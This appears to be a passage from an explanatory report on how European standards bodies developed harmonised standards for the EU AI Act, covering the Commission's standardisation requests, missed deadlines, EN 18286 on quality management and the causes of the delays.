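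The staff also warned that a committee supporting a request commits itself to delivering on time. That commitment became more serious under the final Act, which makes a missed deadline one of the grounds for common specifications.

The briefing also limited what a citable standard could contain. The standard's requirements had to be objectively verifiable, so that two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same result. It could not place obligations on particular economic operators, such as importers, because the law assigns those obligations. It also had to link each clause to the legal provisions that clause supported.

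The Commission later wrote similar conditions into its requests. Its amended request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), adds that a clause that merely refers to another standard cannot be claimed to cover the legal requirements addressed in that standard. This makes it harder to assemble a citable standard from existing ones.

### An illustration: "appropriate" accuracy

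Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The following example does not come from any draft standard.

A clause requiring the exam-software company to make its scoring "sufficiently accurate" would add nothing to the law. A citable standard would have to define an error, describe a test and give a rule for judging the result. For example, it could define an error as the software failing a student whom human examiners passed. The company would have to declare a maximum error rate, say 2%, and then run the software on 2,000 scripts that two examiners had independently passed, from students like those who will sit the exam.

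The software fails 30 of the 2,000, or 1.5%. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.1%. The software passes the test if the standard requires only the measured rate to be below the declared rate, but fails if the whole interval must be below it. Without a rule on this point, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

An annex would link the test to the Act's provision on accuracy metrics and list the parts of Article 15 that the standard does not cover. The standard could not make an importer responsible for repeating the test.

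Under the amended request, the accuracy standard must make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" suitable metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to people. It needs to set metrics for particular types of system only "where justified". A standard can therefore be objectively verifiable and still leave providers much of the choice of level. The request does not settle, for example, whether wrongly failing 2% of students is acceptable. It also defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task, which is broader than a statistical error rate. For exam scoring, this might include giving credit for an unusual but correct answer.

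### The doubt about management systems

The staff doubted that the Commission could cite management-system standards, which describe how an organisation should plan, document and review its work. The doubt was reasonable, because most of the Act's technical requirements concern the product, and a company can follow good procedures and still sell an inaccurate product.

Article 17, however, requires the provider itself to have a quality management system. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, so JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, to fit the article. It became the first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act. The staff were right to doubt ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission could accept a management-system standard written for the Act.

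According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001 out for public enquiry as an ordinary European standard, alongside EN 18286.

### The request and its deadline

The Commission sent member states a draft request on 5 December 2022, the day before the Council agreed its position on the Act. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) covered ten subjects:

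- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

All ten had the same deadline, 31 January 2025. The draft followed the two-phase plan by asking for "European standards", not harmonised ones, and noting that the Commission might amend the request after the Act was adopted.

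The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023 and moved the deadline to 30 April 2025, three months later than in the draft. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. iTeh Standards' *M/593*, a catalogue entry named after the request's official number, lists the approval as a 2023 resolution of CEN's Technical Board but does not give the exact date. The organisations have one month to reply, so they probably accepted by late June 2023, which left about 22 months for the work.

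This commitment was surprising because CEN and CENELEC had wanted at least 36 months to adapt existing machinery standards, yet accepted less than two years to write mostly new ones for AI. They may have feared that refusing would strengthen the case for common specifications. They may also have expected the amended request to set a later deadline.

### What committee officers and staff expected

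The committee's officers were working towards a fixed deadline before the Act's dates were settled. In slides from May 2023, they put question marks beside its adoption and application.

By February 2024 there was a political agreement on the Act, but CEN and CENELEC were less confident about the deadline. In a conference presentation that month, the CEN-CENELEC committee's chair, secretary and vice-chair asked how to build solid harmonised standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years". They mostly proposed drawing on ISO and IEC, other bodies such as IEEE and the OECD, published research, and experts in the cybersecurity committee.

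The same presentation scheduled the committee's own standards on trustworthiness, risk management and data for 2026. The trustworthiness work later included logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, so these standards covered seven of the ten subjects. Less than nine months after the request, the officers were publicly planning to finish most of the work after the deadline it set. This probably did not surprise the European Commission, whose own slides from February 2024 marked the exact date for the standards as still to be confirmed.

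In May 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) still showed the standards arriving in early 2025, although Hilding had co-presented the February slides, which gave a different forecast. The paper was probably repeating the official deadline. The officers' February forecast of when the standards would be ready was more accurate, but they wrongly expected the amended request to add sustainability and generative AI. It kept the same ten subjects.

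After the Act's adoption, CEN and CENELEC account managers Amirifar and Collot wrote in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that the new target was to have the harmonised standards available before August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The article is undated, but they probably wrote it between mid-2024 and June 2025, because it refers to the Act's adoption in 2024 but only to the original standardisation request.

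Amirifar and Collot presented harmonised standards as a way to turn abstract law into "measurable criteria", but acknowledged that some topics, such as trustworthiness, "still suffer from a lack of maturity or scientific consensus". These statements are hard to reconcile because a committee can agree on a procedure for testing robustness while researchers still disagree on what the test measures. An authority would then learn little from a pass about whether the system is safe. Amirifar and Collot did not discuss what JTC 21 should do if the science was not ready by August 2026.

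### Missed deadlines and the small drafting group

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays". The April 2025 deadline passed, and on 23 June the Commission replaced its standardisation request. It now asked for harmonised standards based on the final Act, and for progress reports every three months instead of every six.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to update their work programme, so they could submit it about a week before the standards were due. The date may have been left over from an earlier stage of the discussions. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, gave the deadline as August 2026 and projected delivery in the second half of that year. JTC 21 missed the August 2025 deadline as well.

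On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards paused new projects in JTC 21, according to ETUC, and at a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry was positive, the members' formal vote could be skipped. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gave the new target as the last quarter of 2026.

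Project leaders in JTC 21, who normally steer a draft through its working group, protested because the Boards were giving the last stage of that work to a smaller group. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would remain open to everyone and that the measure was temporary. But where the members skip the formal vote, comments from the enquiry will go into the next version of the standard. The Commission could therefore cite a text that still has a serious gap, even if a disability organisation reported the gap during the enquiry.

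The accelerated route is still more open and consensus-based than the Commission's route to common specifications, which CEN and CENELEC had criticised on both points, but the difference has narrowed.

### The postponement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The law that followed set fixed dates instead. It postponed the duties for uses such as exam scoring and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the first of these duties would have applied.

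Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the original problem will return if the standards are delayed again, because the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the Commission has cited a standard for them.

### The standards in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published at the end of July, says the standard "changes everything" and calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act. The presumption of conformity began only when the standard was cited on 14 October, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

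It was still the only cited standard a week later, when the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, described the rest as under development. JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, but the published ones include technical reports, which set no requirements, and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

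The plans that ETUC reported in December 2025 show how far the remaining work has slipped, even after the Boards intervened.

| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | German enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Logging draft submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
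| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | Comments resolved by end of January 2026 | Under development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | Under development |

The risk management dates come from DIN (2026), and the logging dates from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The logging draft was originally the first part of the trustworthiness framework and also covered transparency and human oversight. Its current description mentions only logging, so JTC 21 has apparently moved the other two subjects elsewhere.

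EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in August 2027, less than four months before companies must comply. The catalogue's forecast publication date for the logging standard is 30 May 2027, which would leave six months for citation and for companies to adapt. The amended request will expire before then, on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends it.

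### Why the standards were late

Legislators contributed to the delay. They published the final Act in July 2024, less than ten months before the original deadline of April 2025, and experts had to check their drafts against the new wording. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office was already indicating in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text. The late text helps explain the missed deadline, but it is a much weaker explanation for the present state of the standards. The amended request kept the scope of the original, and in December 2025, seventeen months after the Act's publication, JTC 21 was still waiting for working drafts on datasets and bias.

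If immature science were the main cause of the delays, standards for an organisation's procedures should arrive before those that measure a system's performance. This is roughly what happened, as the quality management standard came first and those on accuracy, robustness and bias are still in development. The exception is risk management, which is largely a procedure but whose standard was only at the enquiry stage in autumn 2026.

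Disagreement is a better explanation there. In late 2025 the working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft, and was still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. It had already set aside a planned catalogue of AI risks to save time. The group could also reuse less existing work than the officers had hoped in February 2024, because the international risk standard did not suit the Act.

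At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives said that a shortage of expertise largely accounted for the delays. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so the committee had enough members but probably too few who were able and willing to draft. In the December newsletter, ETUC noted that the dataset standard needed more contributions. The officers' 2024 list of the talents they needed had included "People who can write (!)" and, with two exclamation marks, people who could build consensus.

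The Commission's assessments contributed less to the delays. No draft under the request reached public enquiry before autumn 2025, so the formal checks on finished standards cannot explain the two missed deadlines. Earlier reviews caused extra work in at least one case, when the drafting team had to rewrite the cybersecurity draft extensively after the Commission examined it. The Commission now assesses every requested standard before its enquiry. This extra step may save time later, as the Commission cited EN 18286 only three months after its adoption.

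The deadline was also unrealistic. Standards usually take three to five years, so the requested ones could be expected between May 2026 and May 2028. The committee had published the three-to-five-year estimate in March 2022, more than a year before CEN and CENELEC agreed to deliver standards on all ten subjects by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 almost 38 months after the original request, near the short end of the usual range.
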